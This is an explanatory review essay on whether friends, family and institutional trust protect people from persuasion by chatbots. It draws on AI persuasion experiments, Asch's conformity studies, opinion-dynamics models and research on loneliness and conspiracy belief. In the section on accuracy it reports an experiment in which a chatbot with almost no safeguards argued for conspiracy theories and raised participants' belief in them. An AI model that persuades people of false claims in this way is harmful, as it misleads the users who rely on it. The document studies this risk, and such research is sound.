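# Does social embeddedness protect people from persuasion by conversational AI?

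## What embeddedness, persuasion and protection mean

Social embeddedness is the degree to which relationships with other people hold a person, or one of the person's beliefs, in place. People who discuss misinformation often hope that having close friends, a family to talk to and some confidence in courts or newspapers makes someone harder to mislead. Conversational AI systems, or chatbots, run on large language models (programs trained on very large amounts of text) and exchange messages with a person, usually with nobody else present. Do relationships still make people harder to persuade when they are talking privately with a chatbot?

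Suppose a man talks to a chatbot one night about last month's council election, which his candidate lost. The chatbot argues that officials rigged the count, produces figures for every ward and answers each of his objections. By the end of the conversation, he thinks the claim is probably true. The next day he has dinner with four friends, one of whom worked at a polling station. He may or may not mention the claim, and if he does, his friends may laugh at it or agree with it. "Social embeddedness" could refer to several things in this story, and researchers measure them with different questions.

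### Ties, shared belief and trust

A person's embeddedness is the number, closeness and variety of their relationships, regardless of what the other people in them believe. The World Health Organization's plain-language summary, *From loneliness to social connection* (2025), divides social connection into structure (how many people someone knows and how often they meet), function (the help they give and receive) and quality (how the relationships feel). It also separates social isolation, which is having few relationships or little contact, from loneliness, which is the painful feeling that relationships fall short of what one wants. A man with four dinner companions is not isolated but may well be lonely. The same people can therefore rank quite differently on a count of friends and on a loneliness questionnaire, and a finding about one measure does not necessarily apply to the other.

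The embeddedness of a belief is the share of someone's friends and family who hold it. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports experiments in which a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories that the participants believed. It measured embeddedness by asking participants how many of the people close to them had ever said they agreed with the theory, on a slider from none to all. This measure misses friends who agree but have never said so, though that may not be much of a flaw. *Using a Cognitive Network Model of Moral and Social Beliefs* (Dalege and van der Does, 2021) attributes the stubbornness of beliefs about scientific issues partly to people's beliefs about what others think. On that account, a mistaken impression of what one's friends think could make a belief as hard to change as a correct one.

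Institutional trust is confidence in bodies such as government, science, courts and news media. In *Drivers of trust over time* (2026), the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines trust as a belief that another person or institution will act consistently with one's expectation of positive behaviour. It measures trust on a scale from 0 to 10. In its 2025 survey, 40% of people gave their national government a 6 or more, and 43% gave it a 4 or less. People trusted the police, the courts and the armed forces more. Treating a person's trust in institutions as one quantity can therefore mislead. The man in the example may distrust the council and still trust the judge who would hear a complaint about the count.

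Social ties, shared belief and trust in institutions do not always go together. A man might have four close friends whom he sees three times a week, any of whom would drive him to hospital at night, and who are all sure that officials rigged the election. He is highly embedded, and so is the false belief, since everyone close to him shares it. Neither he nor his friends trust the election office. A widow who rarely sees anyone, but reads the local paper and thinks election officials are honest, has few ties, no friend who shares the false belief, and high institutional trust. If "connected" people turn out to resist a chatbot, what that finding means depends on which of these two the researchers would have called connected.

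Whether friends protect a person from persuasion also depends on what the chatbot argues. Friends who believe an election was rigged help the person resist a chatbot arguing that it was fair, but not one arguing that it was rigged.

### How researchers measure a persuasion effect

In the usual experiment, participants rate how much they agree with or believe a statement, from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each participant to a conversation with a chatbot instructed to argue for a position, or to a control conversation about something else. Afterwards, participants rate the statement again. The persuasion effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings after the conversation, and each step on the scale is one percentage point (pp). *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gave its control group a chat on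 a neutral, non-political topic. In *Just the Facts*, control participants talked about firefighters, the American medical system, or cats versus dogs. Some researchers average several ratings of the same issue to reduce noise, as in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), where participants answered three questions before and after the conversation.

The control group is needed because people's answers drift even when nobody tries to persuade them. Participants who answer 95 the first time will, on average, answer somewhat lower the second time, which statisticians call regression to the mean. In the second of Costello and colleagues' two experiments, belief fell by 14.6 points among people who had the full debunking conversation and by 1.4 points among those who talked about something else, so the chatbot's effect was about 13 points. Orchinik and Rand (2026),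 in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warn of this problem in their own data. Their chatbot nearly always argued against the participant's starting side, so the raw change in answers may partly reflect regression to the mean rather than persuasion. Their comparison between people who saw a warning and people who did not is still sound.

Merely using a chatbot can also shift opinions, at least on some subjects. *DeliberationBench* (2026) tested how language models influence users' views of policy proposals, and half of its twelve topics concerned AI chatbots themselves. Participants had a one-in-four chance of chatting about travel instead, so the experiment could separate the effect of discussing a proposal from the effect of having just used a chatbot.

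Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, object that this approach reduces persuasion to short-term attitude change, leaving out behaviour, lasting revisions of belief, and changes in where people look for information. They would keep randomised experiments and add other methods. Their objection is especially relevant to the present question because a survey that ends with the conversation measures people's attitudes before they have had a chance to discuss it with those around them.

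### What would count as protection

A moderator is a trait or circumstance that makes an effect larger or smaller. In this sense, embeddedness protects people if the persuasion effect is smaller among more embedded people. The invented figures below show average belief that officials rigged the election, on the 0–100 scale, after each kind of conversation.

| Invented case | Group | After control chat | After persuasive chat | Persuasion effect |
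|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Isolated | 50 | 64 | 14 pp |
| Protection | Connected | 50 | 58 | 8 pp |
| No protection | Isolated | 60 | 74 | 14 pp |
| No protection | Connected | 40 | 54 | 14 pp |

In the upper case, the chatbot moves isolated people by 14 points and connected people by 8, so the protection is 6 points, or 43% of the effect on isolated people. In the lower case, the chatbot moves both groups equally, so there is no protection. Connected people believe the claim less than isolated people after the persuasive chat, 54 against 74, which could be mistaken for resistance, but they are also 20 points lower in the control group.

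Researchers usually test for moderation with a regression of this form:

belief afterwards = *a* + *b*·*T* + *c*·*C* + *d*·*T*·*C*

Here *T* is 1 for people who had the persuasive chat and 0 for the control group, and *C* is 1 for connected people and 0 for isolated people. The coefficient *b* is the effect on isolated people, *c* is the gap in belief between connected and isolated people without any persuasion, and *d* is the moderation. In both cases *b* is 14. In the upper case *c* is 0 and *d* is −6, and in the lower case *c* is −20 and *d* is 0. A single survey of what lonely and sociable people believe mixes *c* and *d*, and no analysis of it can separate them.

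Even a good estimate of *d* needs careful reading. It is a difference between two differences, so it is noisy. With two groups of equal size, estimating it as precisely as the average effect takes about four times as many participants. Starting positions also matter, because someone already at 95 on a 100-point scale can rise by only 5 points, whatever their social ties. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who already leaned towards the position, and suggested that this may partly reflect the smaller room for change. Finally, experimenters randomise the conversation but not the friendships, so connected people may differ from isolated people in age, health or income, any of which could be the real reason for a smaller effect.

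People can be protected from persuasion by never having the conversation, by being moved less when they have it, or by changing their mind and later returning to their old view. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, take from political science the distinction between receiving a message and accepting it, and note that nearly all research on AI persuasion has looked at acceptance. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, similarly object that experiments enforce exposure, whereas a campaign's chatbot persuades nobody who declines to talk to it. Exposure may matter more than acceptance. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* bases its argument on the observation that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of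 times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely that many times more persuasive than average ones.

Social ties could plausibly protect people by reducing how much they talk to chatbots. *Perspectives on How Sociology Can Advance Theorizing About Human-Chatbot Interaction* (Campos-Castillo, 2026) applies a sociological theory of power and dependence to chatbots and predicts that people depend on one more heavily the fewer alternative sources of companionship they have. The argument is theoretical, but if it is right, some people avoid a conversation that might have persuaded them because they are out with friends. Studies that pay every participant to talk to the chatbot cannot detect this protection.

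Retention is the share of the immediate effect still present at a later survey. It is lower when people return to their old view. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot argued that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Right after the conversation, support for benefits of this sort was 0.363 points higher than in the comparison group on a five-point scale. Five weeks later the gap was 0.206 points, a retention of 57%. We don't know why the effect shrank. People may have forgotten the conversation, seen the news, or argued with a relative. To attribute the decline to friends and family, a study would have to show that the effect fades faster in people who have more of them, or who discussed the issue with them.

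The average lasting change in a group is roughly the chance of having the conversation, times the immediate effect, times the share of that effect that lasts. Suppose half of isolated people and a fifth of connected people have the conversation, and that in both groups it moves them 14 points and 60% of the effect lasts. The average lasting change is then 4.2 points among the isolated and 1.7 among the connected. An experiment testing whether embeddedness moderates the immediate effect would still find no protection, because the conversation moves both groups by the same amount.

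### Resistance and accuracy

None of these measures accounts for whether the chatbot was right. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and were randomly assigned to a chatbot that argued for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a model with almost no safeguards left, belief fell by 12.1 points when the chatbot argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when it argued in favour. The two shifts did not differ significantly in size. The experiment had no control conversation, but earlier experiments of the same design had found almost no change in control groups. A trait that halved both shifts would have prevented about 7 points of error in one group and about 6 points of correction in the other.

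The misled participants then had a second conversation, in which the chatbot rebutted its earlier false claims. The same openness to persuasion that had let the chatbot mislead them also let it correct them, and their belief dropped by 19.2 points, ending below where it had begun.

People sometimes resist corrections that are true. Wardle and colleagues reviewed transcripts of an earlier debunking experiment and found participants who dismissed the chatbot as naive, and one who was less willing than the chatbot to accept official government sources as proof of transparency. The resistance there came from low trust in institutions. Similarly, the four friends who all believe the count was rigged may protect the man very effectively from a chatbot that has the real tallies.

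Orchinik and Rand say the better goal is to make people more discerning rather than more sceptical in general. They gave people a short warning that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may present only one side, which cut attitude change by roughly half. They leave open whether the warning would also weaken persuasion that benefits people. Any protective effect of friends is open to the same doubt until someone tests it with true claims as well as false ones.

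### A private chat and a post in a feed

Older ideas about friends and misinformation were developed around rumours, headlines and posts, which other people can see. In a private chat with an AI, nobody else sees whether the user concedes a point, so the user has no need to save face or defend a side in public. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues list this freedom from judgment, along with personalisation and warmth, among the features that might make such conversations persuasive.

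Chatbots also reply at once. Those that Hackenburg and colleagues tested began to answer in under a second and wrote 294 words on average. The elite debaters they competed with, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, needed about 95 seconds for 54 words. A chatbot can give a full answer within seconds to an objection that might have sat in a comment thread overnight, long enough for someone else to add to it.

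His friends also don't see the chatbot's claim. If he had read in a post that the count was rigged, the friend from the polling station might have seen the same post and replied to it. But what the chatbot told him about the fourth ward was worded for him and appears only on his screen, so she will hear of it only if he tells her.

The boundary is not sharp. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI already writes a growing share of social media posts, and that users call chatbots into public political arguments, where everyone can read the answer. The man could also paste the exchange into a group chat.

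## How relationships could protect, and what a private chat removes

The man who asked a chatbot about the election has four friends, and they could protect him in several ways. They may have given him arguments against the claim that officials rigged the count before he opened the app, and they can correct it the next day. He may not want to hold a view they would laugh at. If nearly everyone around him believed the claim, one friend who didn't could make it easier for him to doubt it. Evenings with friends also leave him less time to talk to the chatbot. And he may ask one of them for advice before he acts on the claim, for example by signing a petition.

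Social scientists developed most of these ideas from the 1940s onwards while studying classrooms, neighbourhoods and the audiences of newspapers and radio. Applying them to a private exchange with software requires inference, and some ideas apply better than others.

### Arguments and corrections from friends

Suppose the friend who worked at the polling station once explained over dinner that observers from both parties watch the clerks count every box. The man can repeat this to the chatbot at midnight. But if the chatbot answers that the observers went home at ten, she would know whether that is true, and he doesn't. He has also heard only the arguments his friends had reason to make. If the chatbot brings up turnout in the fourth ward, which nobody at dinner has ever discussed, he has none of their arguments to draw on.

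More has to go right for a friend to correct a false claim after a chatbot conversation than during it. The user has to mention the claim, the friend has to know it is false, and the user has to trust the friend over the chatbot. If, to use invented fractions, a user mentions a third of the false claims he picks up from chatbots, and his friends know enough to rebut half of those, at least five in six go uncorrected, however convincing the friends are.

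In *Personal Influence* (1955), the sociologists Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld gave friends a larger role than this. Their team interviewed about 800 women in Decatur, Illinois, about times they had recently changed their minds on shopping, fashion, films and public affairs, and the women often credited a conversation with someone they knew. Katz and Lazarsfeld argued that much of what newspapers and radio put out reaches people in a "two-step flow", in which a few people who follow a subject closely take in the media's account and pass it on to friends and relatives who follow it less. An informed friend who thinks a story is nonsense can drop it, or pass it on with a warning.

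A chatbot skips that step by dealing with each person directly. Like a personal contact, and unlike a radio talk, it can also change tack when it meets resistance. Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet, who studied the 1940 presidential election in an Ohio county for *The People's Choice* (1944), thought this was partly why people influence each other. They also thought people enjoy the approval of a friend they have just agreed with, but it is much less clear that a chatbot's approval is worth as much. The Decatur evidence is weaker because it relies heavily on people's memories of what changed their minds, and people may not know.

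### The cost of disagreeing in front of others

Someone who gives up a view that all their friends hold may face teasing, arguments or worse. Fear of this could keep them from changing their mind even when they have run out of reasons for the view. The psychologist Solomon Asch provided the classic evidence that people's answers depend on who they are with.

In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) describes seating a male college student among six to eight others and asking each of them to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The others were in on the experiment, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. The student answered after hearing nearly all of them. People who do this task alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time. The 123 students in the main experiment went along with the majority's wrong answer 36.8% of the time, though about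 a quarter of them never did. According to *Conformity*, a chapter from the open-science teaching project FORRT, Franzen and Mader repeated the line task closely in 2023 and again found that people conform, with an error rate of about a third.

These students gave in to a group that was wrong, so if anything, the experiment shows group pressure doing harm. The same pressure could protect people if it kept them on their friends' side when an outsider argued the opposite. That is plausible, but Asch didn't test it. He also didn't control how well the students knew each other. At one of the three colleges, the others in the group were often the student's acquaintances and sometimes friends, but this was much rarer at the other two. We therefore can't use the 36.8% to estimate how much stronger the pressure is among people who are close.

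In one experiment in *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956), the student's answers were less public. The others still spoke aloud, but he wrote his answers down, supposedly because he had arrived too late to join in. Errors fell to 12.5%, about a third of the usual rate, and nobody followed the majority on the rounds where it was furthest from the truth. Only 14 students took part, too few for a conclusive comparison with the spoken version. All but one also assumed that the experimenter would compare their sheets with the majority's answers, so Asch did not consider the condition fully private.

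Social psychologists distinguish two reasons for going along with a group. People may want to meet others' expectations, which is normative influence, or they may treat what others believe as evidence about the world, which is informational influence. A private chat removes much of the normative influence while it lasts, because the man can concede every point about the fourth ward without being teased. The informational influence remains, because he still knows that four sensible people think the count was fair and can weigh that against the chatbot's figures.

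He risks his friends' disapproval again when he sees them. That may make him drop the claim, or just keep quiet about it. If he keeps quiet, they can't correct him, so friends who are quick to mock a false belief could protect him less than friends who would hear him out.

### One person who disagrees

In the line experiments, students erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, and larger majorities added little. A single ally made far more difference than a few extra opponents. When Asch gave the student a partner who answered truthfully, errors fell to a quarter of their usual level. The students liked the partner and said he inspired confidence, but denied that he was the reason they had resisted the majority.

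This is often taken as a reason to keep a variety of friends, since one sceptic may be enough to stop a false belief from looking unanimous. That reasoning applies when a group is doing the persuading. Someone at home with a chatbot is hearing from only one source, so a sceptical friend has no majority to break up. A lone chatbot could still be persuasive despite the 3.6% figure, because Asch's opponents offered no arguments and the student could see the lines for himself, whereas people can't check an election count just by looking.

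The chatbot may be the dissenter. Suppose all four friends believe that officials rigged the election, and the chatbot is the first to tell the man otherwise. It could make it easier for him to disagree with them, as the truthful partner did for Asch's students. But the partner didn't need to be right to have this effect. In some sessions, Asch had a dissenter choose a line that was even further off than the majority's, and the students' errors still dropped to 9%. Someone whose friends are right about an election may feel just as free to disagree with them after a chatbot contradicts them. Asch's students could check their answers by looking at the lines again, but this person may have nothing to check except more text from the chatbot.

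When the partner joined the majority after six rounds, the students' errors rose to about the level of those who had never had a partner. When he instead left the room, supposedly to see the dean, errors rose less. A user also loses an ally when a chatbot conversation ends, while their friends remain. By analogy, the user might keep some independence from those friends after the chat, but a few more rounds of judging lines are a poor guide to weeks of ordinary life.

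### Friends who share the belief

Friends who share a belief may help someone keep it even after events contradict it. The best-known case is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and several paid observers secretly joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who expected a great flood on 21 December 1954 and a rescue by flying saucers beforehand. The psychologists predicted that committed believers who supported each other would keep their faith when the flood failed to come, and would try harder to win converts. They reported that this happened, and that followers with less support were more likely to lose their faith. If they were right, a chatbot should have trouble changing any belief that a person's friends share, because those friends can restore it afterwards.

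The study has not held up well. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, drew on Festinger's newly unsealed papers and concluded that the book's central claims are false. Martin and her followers had been seeking converts for months before the predicted date, through magazines, letters to editors and talks with visitors. Afterwards the group soon broke up. Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucermen to pick her up physically, and none of the 24 volumes of her later teachings defends the prophecy. Not defending a prophecy is weaker evidence than retracting it, and Martin and her two chief followers went on believing in messages from space. Even so, a group that broke up so soon is a poor example of members sustaining each other's belief.

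The researchers also supplied some of the support. Members took Riecken for an important spiritual figure. Kelly recounts that on the night the prophecy failed, Riecken went outside professing doubts, came back declaring them gone, and saw Martin brighten and start writing the message that explained why God had spared the world. Another observer had won the group's trust with an invented dream about a flood, and Martin took the arrival of such newcomers as independent confirmation. So the papers do contain some evidence that apparent fellow believers, who in this case included several paid researchers, can sustain a belief for a while.

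Later studies of failed prophecies are mixed. Kelly lists several that did not find what Festinger and his colleagues found, including a 1983 study of a Baha'i group whose numbers, conviction and enthusiasm all declined, and Hardyck and Braden's 1962 study of Pentecostals who had expected a nuclear war. The Pentecostals made no effort to win converts after leaving their shelters, which counts against the prediction about recruiting. But they told interviewers that God had been testing them, and they still expected the war. Whether friends make someone hard to persuade depends on whether people keep their beliefs, not on whether they spread them. Case studies can't show that friends have this effect, because people who join such a group, and stay in it, may have had unusually firm convictions to begin with.

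### Company and advice

Friends may also protect someone by being there, so that the person talks to the chatbot only briefly or not at all. This protection acts before the chatbot makes any argument, and it still works when the chat is private. The theory of power and dependence mentioned earlier predicts this for people with plenty of other company.

The number of friends a person has may be the wrong measure, because they may still have nobody to talk to about a particular subject. Campos-Castillo cites a user of Replika, a companion chatbot, who felt less guilty with it about things they liked and "can't say to anyone". That user may have had plenty of friends, but the theory would predict more dependence on the chatbot for subjects they felt unable to raise with any of them. The same could happen to the man with the election claim. If he is sure his four dinner companions will laugh,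 he has nobody to discuss it with, and he is drawn to the chatbot partly by the same privacy that keeps his friends from correcting him.

How much friends protect someone may also depend on when the friendships began. Research on exchanges between people suggests that the longer two people have kept each other company, the more likely they are to pass over new alternatives. If that carries over to chatbots, as Campos-Castillo proposes, friends someone makes after a year of nightly chats would protect them less than friends they had at the start.

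People who have come to believe something may still ask a person they trust before acting on it. Such advice protects their actions more than their beliefs. The man might remain convinced about the fourth ward but, after talking to his sister, decide not to give money to a campaign to overturn the result. Some decisions, such as a large payment from a joint account, involve other people whether or not the person wants advice, but voting is as private as the chat. Campos-Castillo also raises a worry from earlier writing on companion chatbots, that users of a flattering chatbot will stop seeking other people's feedback, in which case the man would consult the chatbot instead of his sister.

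The table below compares these routes. The last column is inference, except for the drop in conformity when Asch's students wrote their answers down.

| Route | When it acts | In a private chat |
|---|---|---|
| Friends supply counterarguments | Before, for use during the chat | Works from memory, but friends can't answer the chatbot's replies |
| Friends correct errors | After | Works only if the person mentions the claim or the subject comes up |
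| Changing one's mind has a social cost | During, if others are watching, and again after | Much weaker during the chat, returns when friends find out |
| One dissenter breaks apparent unanimity | During a group discussion | No group is present, and the chatbot may be the dissenter |
| Company meets needs a chatbot might meet | Before | Still works, by preventing or shortening the chat |
| Trusted people advise before a decision | After the chat, before acting | Works if the person asks someone |

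### How quickly friends could pull an opinion back

The routes that act after the conversation can be put into a simple model. In *Reaching a Consensus* (1974), the statistician Morris DeGroot supposed that people repeatedly replace their opinion with a weighted average of their own and other people's. For one person whose friends don't change their minds, the rule is:

next week's view = (1 − *w*) × own view now + *w* × friends' average view

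Here *w* is the weight of the friends, which reflects both how much the person respects their opinion and how often the subject comes up. If nobody, including him, mentions the claim, *w* is close to zero, even if he cares about his friends a great deal.

Suppose the chat moves the man's belief that officials rigged the count from 40 to 53 on the 0–100 scale, while his friends stay at 40. If his friends' views have a weight of 0.2, his view a week later is 0.8 × 53 + 0.2 × 40 = 50.4. Repeating the calculation gives the first row below. All these numbers are illustrative.

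| Friends' weight and view | After chat | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Shift left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, friends at 40 | 53 | 50.4 | 48.3 | 46.7 | 45.3 | 5.3 points (41%) |
| 0.05, friends at 40 | 53 | 52.4 | 51.7 | 51.1 | 50.6 | 10.6 points (81%) |
| 0.2, friends at 53 | 53 | 53 | 53 | 53 | 53 | 13 points (100%) |

After *t* weeks with friends at 40, the remaining shift is 13 × (1 − *w*)^*t*. In the last row, his friends have had the same conversation and also moved to 53, so nothing pulls him back. When a rumour reaches one member of a circle of five, the other four haven't heard it, but if all five use the same chatbot, the others may have already heard the same thing from it.

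This example has so far kept the friends' views fixed, but they presumably listen to the man as well. He starts at 53 and his four friends at 40, an average of 42.6. If each of the five gives a weight of 0.8 to their own view and 0.05 to each of the others, that average never changes, and over time everyone ends up at 42.6. The man comes down by 10.4 points and each friend goes up by 2.6, which is also 10.4 in total. The friends have protected him, but they have spread the chatbot's influence across the group without reducing it, since the average belief is the same as it was the day after the chat. For the average to fall, someone has to refuse to move, as the friend who watched the count probably would.

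The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen, in *Social Influence and Opinions* (1990), allowed for this kind of stubbornness by letting people keep some weight on the opinion they started with. The result for the man depends heavily on which opinion counts as his starting point. If the chat reset it to 53, and each week he puts a weight of 0.1 on that starting point, 0.7 on his current view and 0.2 on his friends' view of 40, he settles at about 44.3 and permanently keeps a third of the shift, despite his friends' continued influence.

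If his starting point is still the 40 he held before the chat, he can drift back without any influence from his friends. With a weight of 0.2 on that old opinion and none on his friends, his view runs 50.4, 48.3, 46.7, 45.3, the same as in the first row of the table. A researcher who saw only his survey answers could not tell whether he had argued with his friends every week or forgotten what the chatbot told him. For example, the 57% retention after five weeks in Chen and colleagues' tuition experiment fits a friends' weight of about 0.11 and ordinary forgetting at 11% a week equally well.

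Randomising the friends' conversations too could help show whether the shift fades because friends pull people back or because people forget. Some participants' friends would have the same persuasive chat, and others' friends would talk about something neutral. If friends pull people back, the shift should last longer where the friends have changed their views too. If people are just forgetting, it should fade at the same rate in both groups.

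## Studies of friends, family and belief in false or one-sided claims

In *Framing and Deliberation* (2003), the political scientists James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson randomised people's conversations after a one-sided message, though the message was a newspaper article and not a chat. Participants read about a proposal to reform campaign finance. One version of the article treated the proposal as a threat to free speech, and the other as a way to curb special interests. Some participants then gave their opinions straight away. Others first discussed the proposal in small groups, where either everyone had read the same version or the members had read different ones.

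Without a conversation, people's opinions followed the slant of the article they had read. The slant remained when people talked with others who had all read the same version, but disappeared when they talked in a mixed group. Because the groups were formed at random, the conversations almost certainly caused the difference. If the result carries over to chatbots, the man who doubts the election count will get little help from friends who have all had the same chat as he has, but a good deal from friends who have heard the other side.

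The group members were not friends, though, and they talked only once, about a subject the researchers had chosen. When Druckman and Nelson followed up about ten days later, the slant had also disappeared among participants who had not discussed anything. The mixed groups immediately removed an effect that would have faded anyway, so the experiment can't show whether conversation protects people from a more lasting change of mind.

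Disagreement can also harden people's views. *Do Disagreeable Political Discussion Networks Undermine Attitude Strength?* (Robison, Leeper and Druckman, 2018) reviews several studies in which this happened. In one of them, Wojcieszak and Price (2010) found that online group discussions of same-sex marriage, in which people met opposing opinions, did not change attitudes on average. But participants who were already inclined to oppose same-sex marriage became more strongly opposed.

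Talking can also lead people to accept something they had wrongly doubted. In *Iranian scientists and French showers*, participants checked tweets together. Most checked one about Iranian scientists, which 63% of participants had doubted beforehand but which was easy to support with evidence. Depending on the tweet, between 25% and 57% of participants were more sceptical after the discussion than before. Treating scepticism as the goal would mean counting those who came to accept the well-supported tweet as failures. Their beliefs broadly followed the evidence they found, but this tweet had little to do with their cultural identity, and checking was less straightforward for tweets that did.

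### Like-minded and mixed networks

People's friends outside the laboratory may mostly agree with them on a subject or be divided. In *Attitudes in the Social Context* (2004), Penny Visser and Robert Mirabile tested whether this difference affects resistance to persuasion. Their study is the closest thing in the older literature to a test of whether a belief's social embeddedness moderates persuasion.

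*Emerging perspectives on the structure and function of attitude strength* (Eaton, Majka and Visser, 2008) describes how Visser and Mirabile created small networks of students for two of their four studies. The students did group tasks by computer, including discussions of campus issues such as unannounced dormitory searches, and learned what the other members supposedly thought. The researchers had invented these views so that each group appeared either united or divided. Each student later read a message arguing against their own position, and those in divided groups changed their minds more.

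In the other two studies, students and then respondents to a national telephone survey answered questions about their real friends and family, and the pattern was the same. People with divided networks also had more mixed feelings about the issue, and in some of the studies they were less certain of their position. Both differences helped explain why they were easier to persuade.

In these studies, the people who kept varied company were the easiest to persuade, which is a problem for the advice that a wide circle of friends protects against misinformation. Whether being easy to persuade is a weakness depends on what persuades these people, which Levitan and Visser examined in 2008.

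Levitan and Visser asked a national sample how far the people around them shared their political views, then showed each participant either strong or weak arguments against their own position. Eaton and colleagues report that people with mixed networks were persuaded more by the strong arguments than by the weak ones. Like-minded networks seem to have made people harder to persuade, but people in them responded about equally to strong and weak arguments, which suggests that they weren't weighing the arguments closely.

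The mixed group's discernment also has limits. In such an experiment, a "strong" argument is one that readers find compelling, and a chatbot can make a false claim compelling by inventing a turnout figure. Someone who weighs arguments carefully but can't check the figure may be more easily persuaded by the claim than someone who barely listens.

Surveys of real networks raise a further problem, because people with firm views may choose friends who agree with them or wrongly believe that their friends agree. Levitan and Visser (2007) addressed this by following two intakes of university students whose dormitories had been assigned largely by chance. The students misjudged which side their friends were on only about 10% of the time, and those with firm views were no worse at it. On one of two issues, students tended to keep friends who agreed with them, whether or not their own views were firm.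 This is better evidence of cause than an ordinary survey, though the participants were first-year students in new friendships.

Robison and colleagues tested whether people with politically mixed networks held weaker attitudes, using a national American panel from 2008 and 2009. Participants named people they discussed politics with and described up to three of them. The researchers related two measures of disagreement to the extremity and importance of attitudes on eight issues, making 32 comparisons. Only one was statistically significant, and chance alone would produce one or two at the usual 5% threshold. The significant difference, in the extremity of attitudes on same-sex marriage, was small. Extremity was 3.11 on a four-point scale among people with relatively little disagreement in their networks and 2.93 among those with relatively much.

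This doesn't refute Visser and Mirabile, because the panel contained no persuasive message and so couldn't show who would resist one. It also didn't measure certainty or mixed feelings on these issues, and it recorded disagreement about politics in general, though two friends who vote differently may still agree about wiretaps. Robison and colleagues suggest that disagreement may weaken attitudes only when people also meet strong arguments, which ordinary conversations often lack. If so, someone whose friends are divided could hold a firm view for years and still change it when a chatbot argues well against it.

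It is therefore reasonable to think that like-minded friends increase resistance, but the evidence comes largely from work by Visser and her collaborators. It also concerns only one sense of embeddedness, having friends who share your views. Robison and colleagues left out people who had not discussed politics with anyone, so their results can't show whether having friends at all makes a difference.

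### Corrections from friends and strangers

Friends can also correct each other directly. Drew Margolin, Aniko Hannak and Ingmar Weber studied such corrections in *Political Fact-Checking on Twitter* (2018). They collected exchanges in which one user answered another's claim with a link to a fact-checking site, and looked at how the corrected person replied. People were more likely to accept the correction when the two users followed each other than when they were strangers. They found the same pattern in a second set of exchanges from 2015 and 2016.

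These were real corrections of claims people had chosen to post, which few experiments can study. But nobody randomised who corrected whom. Friends may pick easier cases or word their corrections more kindly, and someone who accepts a friend's correction in public may only want to avoid an argument. There is also no evidence of what people who never replied believed.

In experiments in India and Pakistan, Irene Pasquetto and colleagues found that people were more willing to share a correction on WhatsApp if it came from someone close to them or from a member of their own group (*Social Debunking of Misinformation on WhatsApp*, 2022). Sharing can carry a correction into private conversations that professional fact-checkers never see, although people may share a correction without believing it.

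Corrections may not have to come from someone close to reduce false beliefs. In *See Something, Say Something* (2018), Leticia Bode and Emily Vraga showed participants a simulated Facebook feed with a false story about the Zika virus. Corrective stories reduced false beliefs about equally whether other users had posted them or an algorithm had selected them. The users in the feed were not the participants' friends, so the experiment can't show how much more effective a friend's correction would have been.

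Trust in a friend can lead people to accept the friend's false claims as readily as the friend's corrections. Financial regulators use the term "affinity fraud" for schemes that spread through a congregation, club or ethnic community, where members vouch for the investment to each other. Bernard Madoff, whose Ponzi scheme collapsed in 2008, found many of his investors through social and charitable circles. Asking a well-connected friend for advice could have left those investors worse off.

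### Loneliness and conspiracy beliefs

Researchers can't control how many friends people have over a lifetime, so most studies of social embeddedness compare people who feel lonely with those who don't. In *Loneliness trajectories over three decades are associated with conspiracist worldviews in midlife*, Bierwiaczonek, Fluit and colleagues (2024) used data from a Norwegian study that began with 11,985 school pupils in 1992. They analysed the 2,215 who took part in 2020, when most were in their early forties. The Norwegian study measured loneliness five times over the 28 years, and the last survey also measured people's general tendency to see conspiracies.

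People who were lonelier as teenagers were more inclined to see conspiracies in midlife, as were people whose loneliness had grown more. The associations were modest. Teenagers who scored one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) higher on loneliness later scored, on average, 0.11 standard deviations higher on conspiracy-mindedness. For growth in loneliness, the figure was 0.17, or 0.11 after the researchers accounted for depression and anxiety.

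Nobody asked the pupils about conspiracies in 1992, so even with the long interval, the study can't show that loneliness came first. Some pupils may already have held such views and lost friends over them. Bierwiaczonek and colleagues suggest that lonely people may lack the feedback from friends that would correct a developing belief, but their data don't include any such feedback.

In *Owners of a conspiratorial heart?*, Bertlich, Bräscher and colleagues (2025) measured loneliness and conspiracy belief repeatedly during the pandemic, which came closer to separating cause from consequence. They surveyed 1,604 people in Germany up to three times and used five waves of an Austrian panel, each with about 1,500 people. Lonelier people tended to believe more in conspiracies in both countries, with correlations of 0.22 and 0.25. If both traits followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.22 would mean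 that about 57% of the lonelier half were above the median for conspiracy belief, compared with 43% of the less lonely half.

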